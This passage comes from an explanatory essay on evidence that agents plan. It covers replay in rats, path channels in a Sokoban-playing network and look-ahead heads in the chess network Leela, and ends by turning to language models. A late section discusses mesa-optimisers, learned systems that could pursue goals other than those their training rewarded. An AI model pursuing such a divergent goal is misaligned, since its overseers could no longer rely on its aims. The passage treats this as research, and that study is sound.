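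Patching has not shown that the activations representing a follow-up move are sufficient to determine Leela's first move. The measurement records how far support for the original move falls, but not whether it shifts to another move the experimenter chose. To test that, an experimenter could look for pairs of similar positions in which different first moves win, each because of a follow-up on a different square. If the activations are sufficient, copying those for the second follow-up's square into the first position should raise the probability of the second winning move more than copying those for any other square.

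## Does the rest of the system read the path?

Patching the square where Leela's follow-up move lands makes the correct first move less likely, but this result does not show how information gets from that square to Leela's choice. A decoded path passes the fourth test if a later part of the same brain or network takes the path as input and turns it into the next action, and if researchers can trace the influence from the path to the action.

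Decoding a path cannot show whether the rest of the system reads it. A replay decoder combines the rate maps of dozens of cells, but a neuron elsewhere in the rat's brain receives input from only some of those cells, perhaps through several other regions.

Interventions come closer to showing whether the rest of the system reads the path, but their effects can have more than one explanation. Silencing part of the hippocampus, as Gobbo and colleagues did, could keep a path from reaching a decision-making region, but it could also disrupt another region's information about where the rat is.

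To separate such routes, an experimenter can block the connection between the path and the component that supposedly uses it. Call the effect of a path the increase in the probability of a route when the agent represents that route, compared with a control. Then

share carried by the link = 1 − (effect with the link blocked ÷ effect with the link intact)

Suppose that installing a left-arm path in a rat raises its left turns from 30 to 70 per cent, but only from 30 to 40 per cent when the link is blocked. Blocking the link removes 30 of the 40 percentage points, so the link carries 75 per cent of the effect. A low share would be harder to interpret, because a backup route may take over when the link is blocked.

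### Joint replay on the W-track

In rats, the prefrontal cortex is the region most likely to read the replayed path, because it contributes to decisions and its cells are often active during hippocampal ripples. In *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019) recorded the same 216 hippocampal and 154 prefrontal cells while six rats learned the W-shaped track in a single day, over eight sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. The rats paused for about ten seconds at each food well, which left time for several replays.

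At the centre well, where the rat had to choose a side arm, hippocampal replay did not predict its choice. Of 293 forward replays there, 111 traced the path the rat then took and 91 traced the path to the other arm, a difference that could be due to chance. At the side wells, forward replay came to favour the rat's next path as the rat learned the task. But the correct path from a side well always leads back to the centre, and rats with disrupted ripples had learned that part of the task normally. Replay was therefore a better predictor of the next path at the side wells, where rats seem to need replay less.

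The result changed when Shin and colleagues included the prefrontal cells. For each possible path, they measured how strongly each hippocampal cell fired together with each prefrontal cell as the rat ran that path. They then measured the same pairs during a replay and compared the two patterns. The left path gets a high score if the pairs that fire together on the way to the left arm also fire together during the replay.

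When the hippocampus replayed the path the rat took, this joint pattern matched that path better than the alternative, but it favoured neither path when the hippocampus replayed the one not taken. The hippocampal replays were equally clear in both cases, so replay quality does not explain the difference. For future paths, the effect appeared only in the later sessions, when the rats performed well above chance.

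Shin, Tang and Jadhav propose that the hippocampus supplies candidate paths and the prefrontal cortex helps select among them. They call this "prefrontal filtering" in the preprint's abstract and "prefrontal readout" in the published one. The recordings fit either phrase, because they show which paths the two regions represent together but not which region influences the other.

### Why joint activity leaves the direction open

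Suppose a rat has already settled on the left arm before any replay begins, so its prefrontal cells for the left path are close to firing. If the hippocampus replays the left path, those cells fire too, but if it replays the right path, the prefrontal cells for that path don't fire. Joint reactivation would be stronger for the path the rat takes, as on the W-track, even if replay had no influence on the choice.

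Timing provides some evidence for a read-out. Shin and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which hippocampal activity tended to lead prefrontal activity during replay. But a third region could produce this pattern by driving both and reaching the hippocampus first. One candidate is the thalamic region that Golipour and colleagues silenced, which links the hippocampus with the prefrontal cortex. Yu and Frank (2021), in *Prefrontal cortical activity predicts the occurrence of nonlocal hippocampal representations*, also found that prefrontal activity predicts when the hippocampus represents places away from the animal. Influence could therefore run both ways, with the prefrontal cortex prompting a sequence and then responding to it.

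*Prefrontal cortical neurons are selective for non-local hippocampal representations* provides better evidence that prefrontal cells respond to the content of replay. The study recorded neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex while rats learned a spatial memory task in a Y-shaped maze. Some prefrontal neurons responded strongly to replay of one arm rather than another, even though they did not distinguish the arms when the rat was moving through them. When the hippocampus represented a distant arm while the rat was running, these neurons tended to prefer the same arm as during replay, and this selectivity predicted the rat's future choice.

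These neurons tracked the place the hippocampus represented rather than the rat's actual location. A read-out would need this property, because a path is useful for a decision only if downstream regions can distinguish it from the rat's current position. However, the experiment did not test whether altering a replay would change the prefrontal response and the rat's choice.

### Prefrontal replay without the hippocampus

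The prefrontal cortex can also produce sequences of its own. *Replay of Behavioral Sequences in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Rule Switching* (2020) reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus of rats that had to switch between a place-based rule and a cue-based rule on a plus-shaped maze. Their prefrontal cells encoded the rat's progress from start to goal. During pauses, these cells replayed ordered sequences of such positions, and more of this replay was associated with better rule switching. According to a seminar abstract on World Wide, a site that lists science talks, hippocampal replay was associated with worse performance and occurred independently of prefrontal replay.

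This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prefrontal cortex simply reads hippocampal paths, at least in this task. The results may differ because the tasks require different information. On the W-track, the rat has to remember which arm it visited last, which the hippocampus is well suited to supply, whereas on the plus maze it has to work out which rule applies. A prefrontal sequence that represents only progress from start to goal could not specify which arm to enter, so it may be a rehearsal of the task rather than a route.

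Prefrontal cells may also signal a coming choice without help from replay. Den Bakker and Kloosterman argue in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning* that some do so independently of ripples, though reviewers for the journal eLife were not convinced that these cells are a separate population from those active during ripples. A region that receives a path may also use it for something other than the next choice. *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex* concludes that fast prefrontal sequences in mice are more likely to help evaluate outcomes than to plan actions.

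In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) found that slow sequences, which unfold over seconds as a rat runs, represented the current choice in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, while fast theta sequences in the hippocampus represented alternatives. We would expect this pattern if some process converts candidate paths into an adopted plan, but the recordings do not identify that process.

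*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* predicts that prefrontal activity should shift after a replay, making the replayed actions more likely if the path turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This pattern would be harder to explain by shared activity, because if a rat had already decided, its prefrontal activity would lean towards the chosen arm whatever the replay showed. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is that an animal's intentions and history also affect what it replays.

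### A model with a working read-out

*Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (Ehsani and Cheng, 2026) describes a simulated rat that illustrates every step by which a sequence could lead to an action. The rat's place cells form a sheet in which cells for neighbouring places excite each other. They also connect to a ring of action cells, each representing one heading. Action cells with similar headings excite one another and inhibit the rest, so activity on the ring normally settles into a single bump. The rat moves in the average direction of the active action cells.

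Reward shapes the connections between places and actions. In the model, the strength w of a connection changes at the rate

dw/dt = c × (n − b)

Here c is a fading trace of how much the two cells have recently fired together, n is the level of a dopamine-like reward signal, and b is a threshold. A connection therefore grows if its two cells were active together shortly before a reward. Shorter routes produce stronger connections, because less of the trace has faded when the rat reaches the goal.

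As the simulated rat runs, activity in the sheet spreads ahead of it along the learned route. Within about 75 milliseconds, the place cells for locations further along the route also drive their own action cells. If the headings are similar enough, the bump in the ring moves towards their average.

Suppose the rat has learned to reach food by running east and then turning north. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every place in the sequence have equal influence on the ring:

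| Places the sequence includes | Their actions | Resulting heading |
|---|---|---|
| The present place only | East | Due east |
| Three places | East, east, north | 27 degrees north of east |
| Four places | East, east, north, north | 45 degrees north of east |

The further the sequence reaches, the more the rat cuts the corner. In the simulations, the rat began with an indirect route and found shorter ones this way. Cutting the connections from the places ahead to the ring, while leaving intact those from the current place, should make the rat run due east again, which is the kind of result to look for in a read-out test.

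In the model, the effect of a sequence also depends on the component that reads it. When a long sequence contained very different headings, the ring often failed to settle on one. Averaging candidate paths would also work badly. If a rat's hippocampus alternated between representing the left and right arms of a fork, as in the recordings by Kay and colleagues, the average would point at the wall between them. To compare candidate paths, a rat needs a component that keeps them separate until it chooses one.

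In the model, replay during rest also changes the connections between place cells and action cells, and the simulated rat often takes a shorter path on its next run. In this case the rat is learning for later runs rather than using the replayed path to make a present choice.

Ehsani and Cheng built the connection from place cells to action cells into their model, so the model is not evidence that rats have such a pathway. It does give experimenters a specific pathway to look for.

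### From arrows to a move in the DRC

The DRC's read-out emerged from training rather than design. In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues traced its five stages through the network's weights.

The network holds the arrows for the boxes in 20 box-movement channels, then copies them into 10 player-movement channels, shifted by one square. To push a box down, for example, the player has to stand above it, so the arrow moves up a square. The player-movement channels also contain the player's walks between pushes.

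Four next-action channels follow, one for each direction, and they respond only at the player's square. To isolate that square, the network subtracts box arrows from player arrows in some places and uses another channel that marks where the player is standing. Arrows for one direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three. By the second of the three ticks before a move, the correct channel is strongly active at the player's square.

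Each of four pooled channels then takes the highest activity anywhere in one next-action channel and copies it to every square of the board, so the output layers can use these pooled channels to give each move a probability without first locating the player.

Take the small board used earlier, with its original target at D2. The box is at B2, and the player has just reached A2. In simplified form, the signal for "right" passes through the network like this:

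| Stage | Where "right" is active |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | B2 and C2 |
| Player-movement channels | A2 and B2 |
| Next-action channel | A2 |
| Pooled channel | Every square |
| Output layers | "Right" becomes the most probable move |

A map of arrows creates a problem if two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The DRC stores the later direction in a separate long-term channel. While the earlier arrow is active, it suppresses the short-term channel for the later direction. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the later arrow moves into the short-term channel. After each move, signals from the new board erase the arrow the agent just followed, so the next one can take effect.

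Taufeeque and colleagues tested the stages by editing the channels at 10,000 steps. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take a different action they had specified.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Player-movement | 53.2% |
| Box-movement | 86.3% |
| Box- and player-movement | 88.1% |
| Next-action | 98.9% |
| Pooled | 99.7% |

The two highest scores are weaker evidence of a plan than they appear, because any network that chooses moves must have some activity near its output that determines the next move, even if it only reacts to the current board. The scores matter here because the weights connect these channels to arrows that reach many moves ahead, and because editing those arrows usually changes the move too.

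The evidence is weakest for the player-movement channels, which score slightly below what an agent moving at random would score under the same rule. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, but the test also included steps where the player was pushing one. Repeating the test without those steps would show whether this fully explains the low score.

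The channel results also help explain why the earlier probe for the player's direction barely steered the agent. That probe gave weight to channels that only correlate with the path, so part of each edit changed channels that could not help steer the agent. To test a read-out, an experimenter should therefore edit the activity that later components use, which may not be the activity that gives the best prediction.

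Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They traced the detailed pathway in only one trained network, though the main findings also held in four others.

### One attention head in Leela

Leela scores a move from only its starting and ending squares, which limits where a read-out could be. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the checkmate on h4, anything Leela works out at h4 can raise the knight move's score only by first affecting g6 or the knight's starting square through the attention heads.

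Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn, and one had a much larger average effect than any other. This head, called L12H12, is the twelfth head in the twelfth layer. What it adds to g6 is

sum over squares j of A(g6, j) × v(j)

where v(j) is information the head takes from square j, and A(g6, j) is the attention weight that sets how much of it reaches g6. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights in the head. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of them all was the weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

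The researchers then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. This fits where the important information is found in the network. Patching the third move's square does a lot of damage in the tenth and eleventh layers, but the first move's square matters most after the twelfth.

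This experiment tests a link directly, which the rat recordings and the edits to the DRC's channels do not. But removing the link had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so L12H12 cannot be Leela's only read-out. Other heads may carry the same information. Leela also has an unusual component that uses the whole board to help set every attention weight, so information at h4 could change how other squares affect g6 without passing through the weight that Jenner and colleagues removed.

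### Working out what the next move would do

Other heads seem to help Leela assess a future move before the result reaches the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and found heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves: 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. A knight head, for instance, links squares a knight's move apart.

If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could pass on information about what a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. They left the link to the square the piece came from intact, so Leela could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, because otherwise there might be no later consequences to assess.

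The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking a random square or the heads for other pieces had little effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

The 60 per cent figure does not show that these heads are a more important route than L12H12, because the experiment removed about 1,800 attention weights for a rook, instead of one, and used a different set of puzzles. The piece-movement heads probably also do simpler work, such as finding the pieces that a rook attacks now. Still, the results suggest that the future move is more than a label stored at a square, because Leela's later computation depends on what the piece could do from there.

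### A head that serves later moves

Cruz found that in longer puzzles L12H12 can also carry information from the fifth move's landing square back to the first. The head responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player's next move lands somewhere else. It responds to this pattern whether it occurs in the first three moves of the line or two moves later, so it isn't following a rule that applies only to the third move.

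Its role depends heavily on the puzzle:

| Type of puzzle | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|
| The first two moves land on one square and the third on another | L12H12 |
| The first three moves all land on one square | Two heads in the eleventh layer |
| The first three moves land on three different squares | No single head stands out |
| Some longer lines, especially without checkmate | L12H17, another head in the twelfth layer |

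L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Leela therefore seems to have several partial read-outs, each suited to certain tactics, and researchers have not found one for every type of puzzle. This specialisation fits Cruz's caution that the network may be matching sophisticated patterns. But a network that matches patterns can still use a future move to make its choice, so specialisation is stronger evidence against a general planning method than against a read-out.

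A read-out also does not guarantee that the agent follows the path, as Leela's forgotten puzzles show.

### Blocking the link in networks and rats

The evidence for a read-out is most complete in the DRC, where researchers can follow the path through the weights to the move. In Leela they have found part of the route, and in rats they have mostly found correlations. A different experiment would add most in each case:

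| | Component that receives the path | Best evidence | Most useful next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Next-action channels | Weights that copy the arrows, and edits at each stage | Install a new arrow while holding the next-action channels fixed |
| Leela | The first move's landing square | Removing one attention weight makes the correct move less likely | Block several heads together in puzzles where none stands out |
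| Rats | Probably the prefrontal cortex | Joint replay is stronger for the path the rat takes | Block signals from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex during replay |

A simple experiment on the DRC is to change the arrows while holding the next-action channels fixed. If the agent keeps to its original move, the arrows act only through those channels. If it sometimes makes the new move, the arrows can also affect its choice by another route.

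To interrupt particular replays in rats, the equipment has to identify a path before the replay ends. Blocking the connection would avoid this problem, because the experimenter could silence it during a random half of all replays and sort them into left-arm and right-arm replays afterwards. If the prefrontal cortex reads the path, replay should predict the rat's choice less well when the connection is silenced. If the rat had already decided and its decision shaped the replay, replay should predict the choice about as well with the connection silenced as without.

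The W-track would be a poor place to try this. Of the 202 forward replays of side-arm paths at the centre well, 55 per cent matched the rat's choice. The experimenter would need roughly 1,600 such replays in each condition to reliably detect a fall from 55 to 50 per cent. The effect might be larger in a task where one arm is clearly better than the other and the rat has only just learned which.

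## Having a plan and working one out

An agent could pass all four tests without working out a plan. For example, a warehouse robot could store one route from its charging dock to each of 20 shelves. When an order arrives, the robot looks up the route to the right shelf, copies it into working memory and follows it. An experimenter who decodes that memory can predict where the robot will go. A new order changes the decoded route at once, before the robot has moved. If the experimenter erases the route from working memory, the robot can't reach the shelf. The motor controller also reads the route turn by turn.

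The robot has a plan in the wide sense, but it only retrieves routes that an engineer worked out. The four tests concern what a path does once the agent has it. An experimenter also has to study how the path arises to find out whether the agent worked it out.

Retrieval is less plausible in unfamiliar situations. If any three of the warehouse's 30 aisles may be closed on a given day, there are 4,060 possible combinations, and the robot would need 81,200 stored routes. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 faces far more possible situations. It has about 1.3 million parameters and solves 99.3 per cent of new test levels, so it can't be looking up a complete solution to each one. It could still have learned fragments, such as the usual way to get a box out of a corridor, and joined them together. Whether that counts as planning depends on whether the network checks that the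 joined fragments solve the level.

Four further kinds of evidence would suggest that an agent worked out its path, though retrieval can imitate each of them:

| Evidence | What the experimenter would see | How retrieval could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in steps | Partial routes grow and join up | The agent recalls a stored route piece by piece |
| Evaluation | Routes that hit an obstacle weaken | Each stored route comes with a stored score |
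| Comparison | Two routes are present, and the agent keeps one | Two stored routes match the same cue |
| Benefit from more time | Waiting before acting improves the route and the result | A slow look-up has time to finish |

Interventions can separate the two explanations. For example, if a false signal of a wall makes the agent abandon a half-built route and build another, a stored score can't explain the change. Planning also doesn't require comparing routes. An agent that builds one route, checks that it reaches the goal and follows it has planned in Bush and colleagues' sense.

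### A network that chooses when to simulate

Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar built a network that works out routes in a known way, then compared it with people and rats. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, the network has to find a hidden reward in a small maze and keep returning to it from new starting points. At any moment, it can either move one square or simulate a path of up to eight moves. A move takes 400 milliseconds of a 20-second episode and a simulation takes 120, so simulating leaves less time to collect rewards.

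To simulate a path, the network picks imagined moves according to its current preferences and predicts where each would lead. It then receives the imagined path as an input, along with a prediction of whether the path reached the goal. The researchers built in this ability, but the network had to learn when to use it and what to do with the result.

When the researchers made the trained network run more simulations before setting off, it needed fewer steps to reach the goal, and the improvement continued up to at least 15 simulations. The network improved much less when it went through the same process but never received the simulated paths, so extra computation alone didn't explain the improvement. This control also rules out the possibility that the network was just slow to retrieve an answer.

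Among simulations that started from the same situation, those that reached the goal also made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and those that failed made it less likely. The network therefore evaluated the path instead of just copying it. It evaluated one path at a time, without holding two complete routes at once.

The network tended to simulate in the same situations where 94 people paused to think in a similar maze. Both did so more when they were far from the goal. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of simulating was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for distance from the goal. The pauses are consistent with people working out a route, but they don't show what computation took place.

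Jensen and colleagues reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats in the arena with changing barriers. They called a replay successful if it reached the Home well without crossing a barrier. Before journeys Home, the rat's next move matched the start of a successful replay more often than the start of an unsuccessful one. The difference didn't appear before journeys to the unpredictable wells, where the rat couldn't know which replays were successful.

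A rat that already knew the way Home would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also looked at pauses with at least three replays. If each replay improves the rat's preferences, later replays in a pause should succeed more often. They did, and the difference between the first and third replays was unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that this increase could also arise because a rat may be more likely to stop replaying after a success. Suppose every replay has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the rat stops after half of its successes but only a fifth of its failures. Among pauses with at least three replays, the first and second would each succeed only 38 per cent of the time, because successes tend to end the series early. The third would still succeed 50 per cent of the time, so success would appear to rise even though earlier replays did nothing to improve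 later ones.

That explanation predicts no difference between the first and second replays. In the recordings, the second was better than the first, which favours gradual improvement, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Early stopping is also less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward, whatever they had replayed.

### When people replay before choosing

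Wimmer and colleagues linked replay before a choice with the usefulness of planning. Their task had two imaginary worlds, each with two starting screens. Each screen offered a choice between two shapes, and the choice led to one of two paths, which were the same for both screens in a world. Each path was a series of three pictures that ended in a number of points, and that number changed gradually over the session.

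If the starting screen was the same as last time in that world, a person could simply repeat a choice that had been well rewarded. If the screen was different, they had to work out which of the new shapes led to the well-rewarded path. Forward replay before the choice was stronger when the screen had changed, both for the path the person went on to choose and for the other one, as we would expect if people were considering both.

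The researchers also tested whether people were just trying harder to remember a screen they hadn't seen for a while. If so, replay should have increased gradually with the time since they last saw it, but the data better fitted a single increase whenever the screen changed.

However, people could do the task without running through a path. They made only one choice per trial, at the start, so they could have remembered that a shape led to, say, "the path with the factory" and that this path was giving high rewards. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may replay the steps by default, even when they don't need to. The replay fits planning well, but the experiment doesn't show that people used it to work out their choice.

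### How the DRC builds a path

Researchers can directly follow how the DRC builds a path. In their path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues trace this process to the small filters that carry activity from one square to its neighbours.

Filters that detect boxes and targets first create short pieces of path beside them. Other filters then extend these pieces one square at a time. If a box is due to move right from one square, they strengthen "right" on the next square. Working backwards from a target, they strengthen "right" on the square to its left, since a box pushed right from there would land on the target. The filters therefore contain the part of a model of the game that describes how each push changes a box's position.

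A separate set of filters lets a path turn. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls, targets and other boxes contribute negative activity that stops a path from running through or past them.

The same filters can remove a path that fails. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. The negative activity at the second wall spread back along the path towards the junction. As the first branch weakened there, the other branch became active, grew and joined the path coming from the box.

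To check that the walls were responsible, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones. The network stopped backtracking and tried to connect the path through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which an arrow had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making the negative value positive kept the arrow from weakening in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49 per cent in the channels for moves coming up soon. The second figure may be lower because negative activity has other uses in those channels.

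This is good evidence of evaluation, because the network keeps or drops the beginning of a route depending on what happens at the end. If it were using a stored route with a stored score, a change at a single wall wouldn't have this effect.

The mechanism also explains some of the network's failures on large boards. In a long zigzag corridor, arrows fade with distance, and the two ends of the path may never meet. The network solves such levels up to 15 squares on a side. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend its activity by 1.2, it solved them up to 25. This improvement is what we would expect if the network builds paths by extending them.

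### Two equally good routes

When a box can take two routes, the network has to settle on one. In an example from the path-channel study, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down.

By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box's square. Both paths keep growing from the box and the target, while each direction's channels strengthen their own activity and suppress the channels for the other directions at the same square. Four ticks later, "down" is dominant at the box's square. The paths keep changing until only the route that starts with "down" remains.

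A simplified rule shows how a small lead can decide the matter. At each tick, let each direction gain half the amount by which it exceeds the other, or lose half the amount by which it falls short:

| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The lead doubles at every tick, but after one more "right" it would drop to zero. In the real network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which is enough to break a tie.

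In a similar level, the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents two candidate paths at once, and suppression between them selects one. Because the routes were equally good, this example can't show whether the network usually selects the better one.

### What extra time does for the DRC

A network that builds its paths one square at a time should do better if it has more time to build them. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues held the agent still for six steps at the start of each level, and its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. When they held it still for more than 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly from its peak. The levels that the agent solved only with extra time tended to have longer solutions.

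The researchers also looked at levels that the agent solved only with the delay. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the others. Bush and colleagues' finding that decoded paths improve over 15 extra ticks helps explain the benefit. These results suggest that the extra time stops the agent from committing to a push before it has worked out the rest.

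The agent also delays when nothing forces it to, walking in circles near the start of some levels despite the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training encouraged it because it gives the network time to improve its path. In their data, the decoded path grew by 2.0 squares per step while the agent circled and by 1.4 at comparable moments in other levels. Its F1 score also rose faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.

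Paths could grow faster during circles simply because they are shorter to begin with, so the interventions are more convincing. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the circles it would otherwise have made in its first five steps. In another test, the researchers held the agent still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same route as it had after walking the circle, for 30 steps or more. Most circles evidently mattered because of the time they took, not because of where the agent walked.

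The researchers also trained new agents that could choose to wait. When waiting carried a smaller penalty than moving, these agents waited more and circled less, and the combined number of waiting and circling steps stayed roughly constant. This is hard to explain if circling is just a mistake, though the researchers think a few circles are accidental.

An agent could pace even if its network doesn't represent that its plan is unfinished. If no complete path leads to the player's square, no push has strong support, and the agent may wander until some push does. Training would then favour wandering that returns to the same place over wandering that pushes a box.

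To see when this benefit appears during training, Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better a probe could decode the path from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given five steps to think. Growing skill at Sokoban could have raised both measures, but the benefit is not just another measure of skill, because in the 2024 study it slowly shrank on medium-difficulty levels late in training while the agent went on solving more of them.

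### The dispute over search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search explicitly. They found no sign that it held several plans at the same time, and no mechanism for choosing between them. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how much work a level required from A*, a standard search program that explores positions one after another.

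Bush and colleagues interpreted the same kind of network differently. The paths they decoded grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, which the researchers called parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, the agent first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would use for a box. These were also selected examples.

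The path-channel study, which shares several researchers with the 2024 study, largely supports the second interpretation. It found two routes active at the same time and the connections that select between them. The lack of a relationship with A* is also less surprising, because A* examines the squares of an open room one by one, while the DRC can extend paths across all of them in the same tick.

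The 2024 definition of search requires an agent to select the plan with the best predicted outcome, and it is still disputed whether the DRC does. An experiment in the path-channel study suggests that it doesn't always. The researchers placed two unfinished routes for one box in the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each ended two squares from the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, although it meant at least six more steps and 0.6 fewer points. When the longer route ended three squares from the target and the shorter one still two, the network kept the shorter one.

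The network seems to select whichever route connects first or most strongly. In ordinary play, this is usually the shorter route, because it takes fewer ticks to build. So the DRC generates candidate paths, discards those that hit obstacles and selects among the rest, but it does not appear to calculate the length of each and choose the shortest. It searches in a loose sense, using a rule that works well when it builds every route from scratch.

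### Rival lines in Leela

Leela has no extra ticks, so an experimenter can't give it more computation on a position. Evidence for search has to come from signs that it evaluates more than one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test for this. They studied a single line in unusually complex positions, and say they can't describe the algorithm behind the look-ahead.

Cruz looked for puzzles with two rival lines. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and assign a high probability to one continuation after each. The two first moves and their follow-ups all had to land on different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Around 600 of about four million puzzles qualified.

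When Cruz patched the square where either line's follow-up lands, Leela often became more likely to play the first move of the other line. Information about both follow-ups was therefore present in the same pass, and both affected the choice.

A process simpler than comparison could also produce this result. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose A and B have 45 per cent each and all other moves share 10. If patching halves the odds of B relative to the other moves, A rises to 58 per cent, even if the network scored A without using any information about B. Cruz's analysis of the head L12H12 is consistent with separate scoring, because the head appears to carry information back along each line independently.

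An experimenter could check this by weakening B and measuring the ratio of A's probability to that of a third, unrelated move. If Leela scores the moves separately, that ratio would stay the same, so a change would mean the two lines interact before the final step.

Even if Leela scores the two lines separately, it would meet a modest standard for comparison, because it would be following both and favouring the one with more support. But the evidence is weaker than for the DRC. Each group in the main analysis contained between 36 and 111 puzzles, the effects varied between groups, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela noticeably preferred one of the moves from the start. Researchers have not yet observed Leela building a line, rejecting it and replacing it, as they have with the DRC.

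### The goal behind a plan

In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the DRC's planning that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. They credit the term to a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. Researchers have since studied whether such a system could end up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

They regard the DRC as pursuing a goal by internal reasoning, because it builds routes to targets and selects among them. They also argue that it has something like its own measure of value, because activity is high along routes that lead to targets and negative at obstacles. This measure leaves out the 0.1-point penalty for each step, so it differs from the training reward, though harmlessly.

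The first part is reasonable if a mesa-optimiser is any learned system that reasons its way towards a goal. It is weaker if optimising means finding the best option by some standard. The network kept a 13-square route instead of a 7-square one, and the researchers report that moving the player by one square can change its plan for no apparent reason. They have described how the network finds a route for each box, but not how it evaluates whole solutions to a level, and they can't yet explain how it decides when to switch boxes.

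The second part depends on where one looks for the goal. The strength of the arrows doesn't reflect the step cost, but training may have built that cost into the process, since short routes normally connect first. The researchers also think the network estimates its future reward by counting the squares on its planned paths. If so, the network contains information about the solution's length but doesn't use it to choose the route.

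A plan shows where an agent is heading but not always why. A person walking to a railway station may want to catch a train or buy a newspaper there, and the route is the same either way. In ordinary Sokoban levels, an agent whose goal is to finish the level would plan the same pushes as one whose goal is to get as many boxes as possible onto targets, so decoding the arrows more accurately would not show which goal the agent has.

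A level that can't be finished would help show which goal the agent has. Suppose one of the four boxes starts stuck in a corner with no target, while the other three have clear routes. An agent whose only goal is to finish the level has no reason to push any box. An agent whose goal is to put boxes on targets should still plan routes for the other three. So should an agent whose goal is reward, because each box placed on a target earns a point and the penalty per step is the same whether the agent pushes boxes or walks in circles. To separate these last two goals, researchers could add squares that look like targets but give no reward, then test whether the agent still plans routes to them after it has had a chance to learn the difference.

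## The same tests applied to language models

Many AI agents run on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For such an agent, the future path is a series of words, steps or actions it has not yet written. A language model makes one forward pass for each token, as Leela does for each chess position, but its attention heads can use activations from all the earlier tokens. A word the model represents early in a sentence can therefore influence everything it writes afterwards.

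### Useful now or computed for later

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why its activations should contain information about later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations, breadcrumbs and pre-caching. Breadcrumbs are information that helps predict the next token and also happens to help predict later ones. In a story about a doctor, for example, representing the medical setting helps the model predict both the next word and the word "patient" ten words later. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one.

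Pre-caching can arise because ordinary training adjusts earlier computation to reduce later errors. If L_j is the error in the prediction made at token j, and n is the last token, the computation at token i learns to reduce

L_i + L_(i+1) + … + L_n

Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models, in which the computation at token i is optimized to reduce only L_i. These models can still read earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use. If pre-caching matters, myopic models should do worse.

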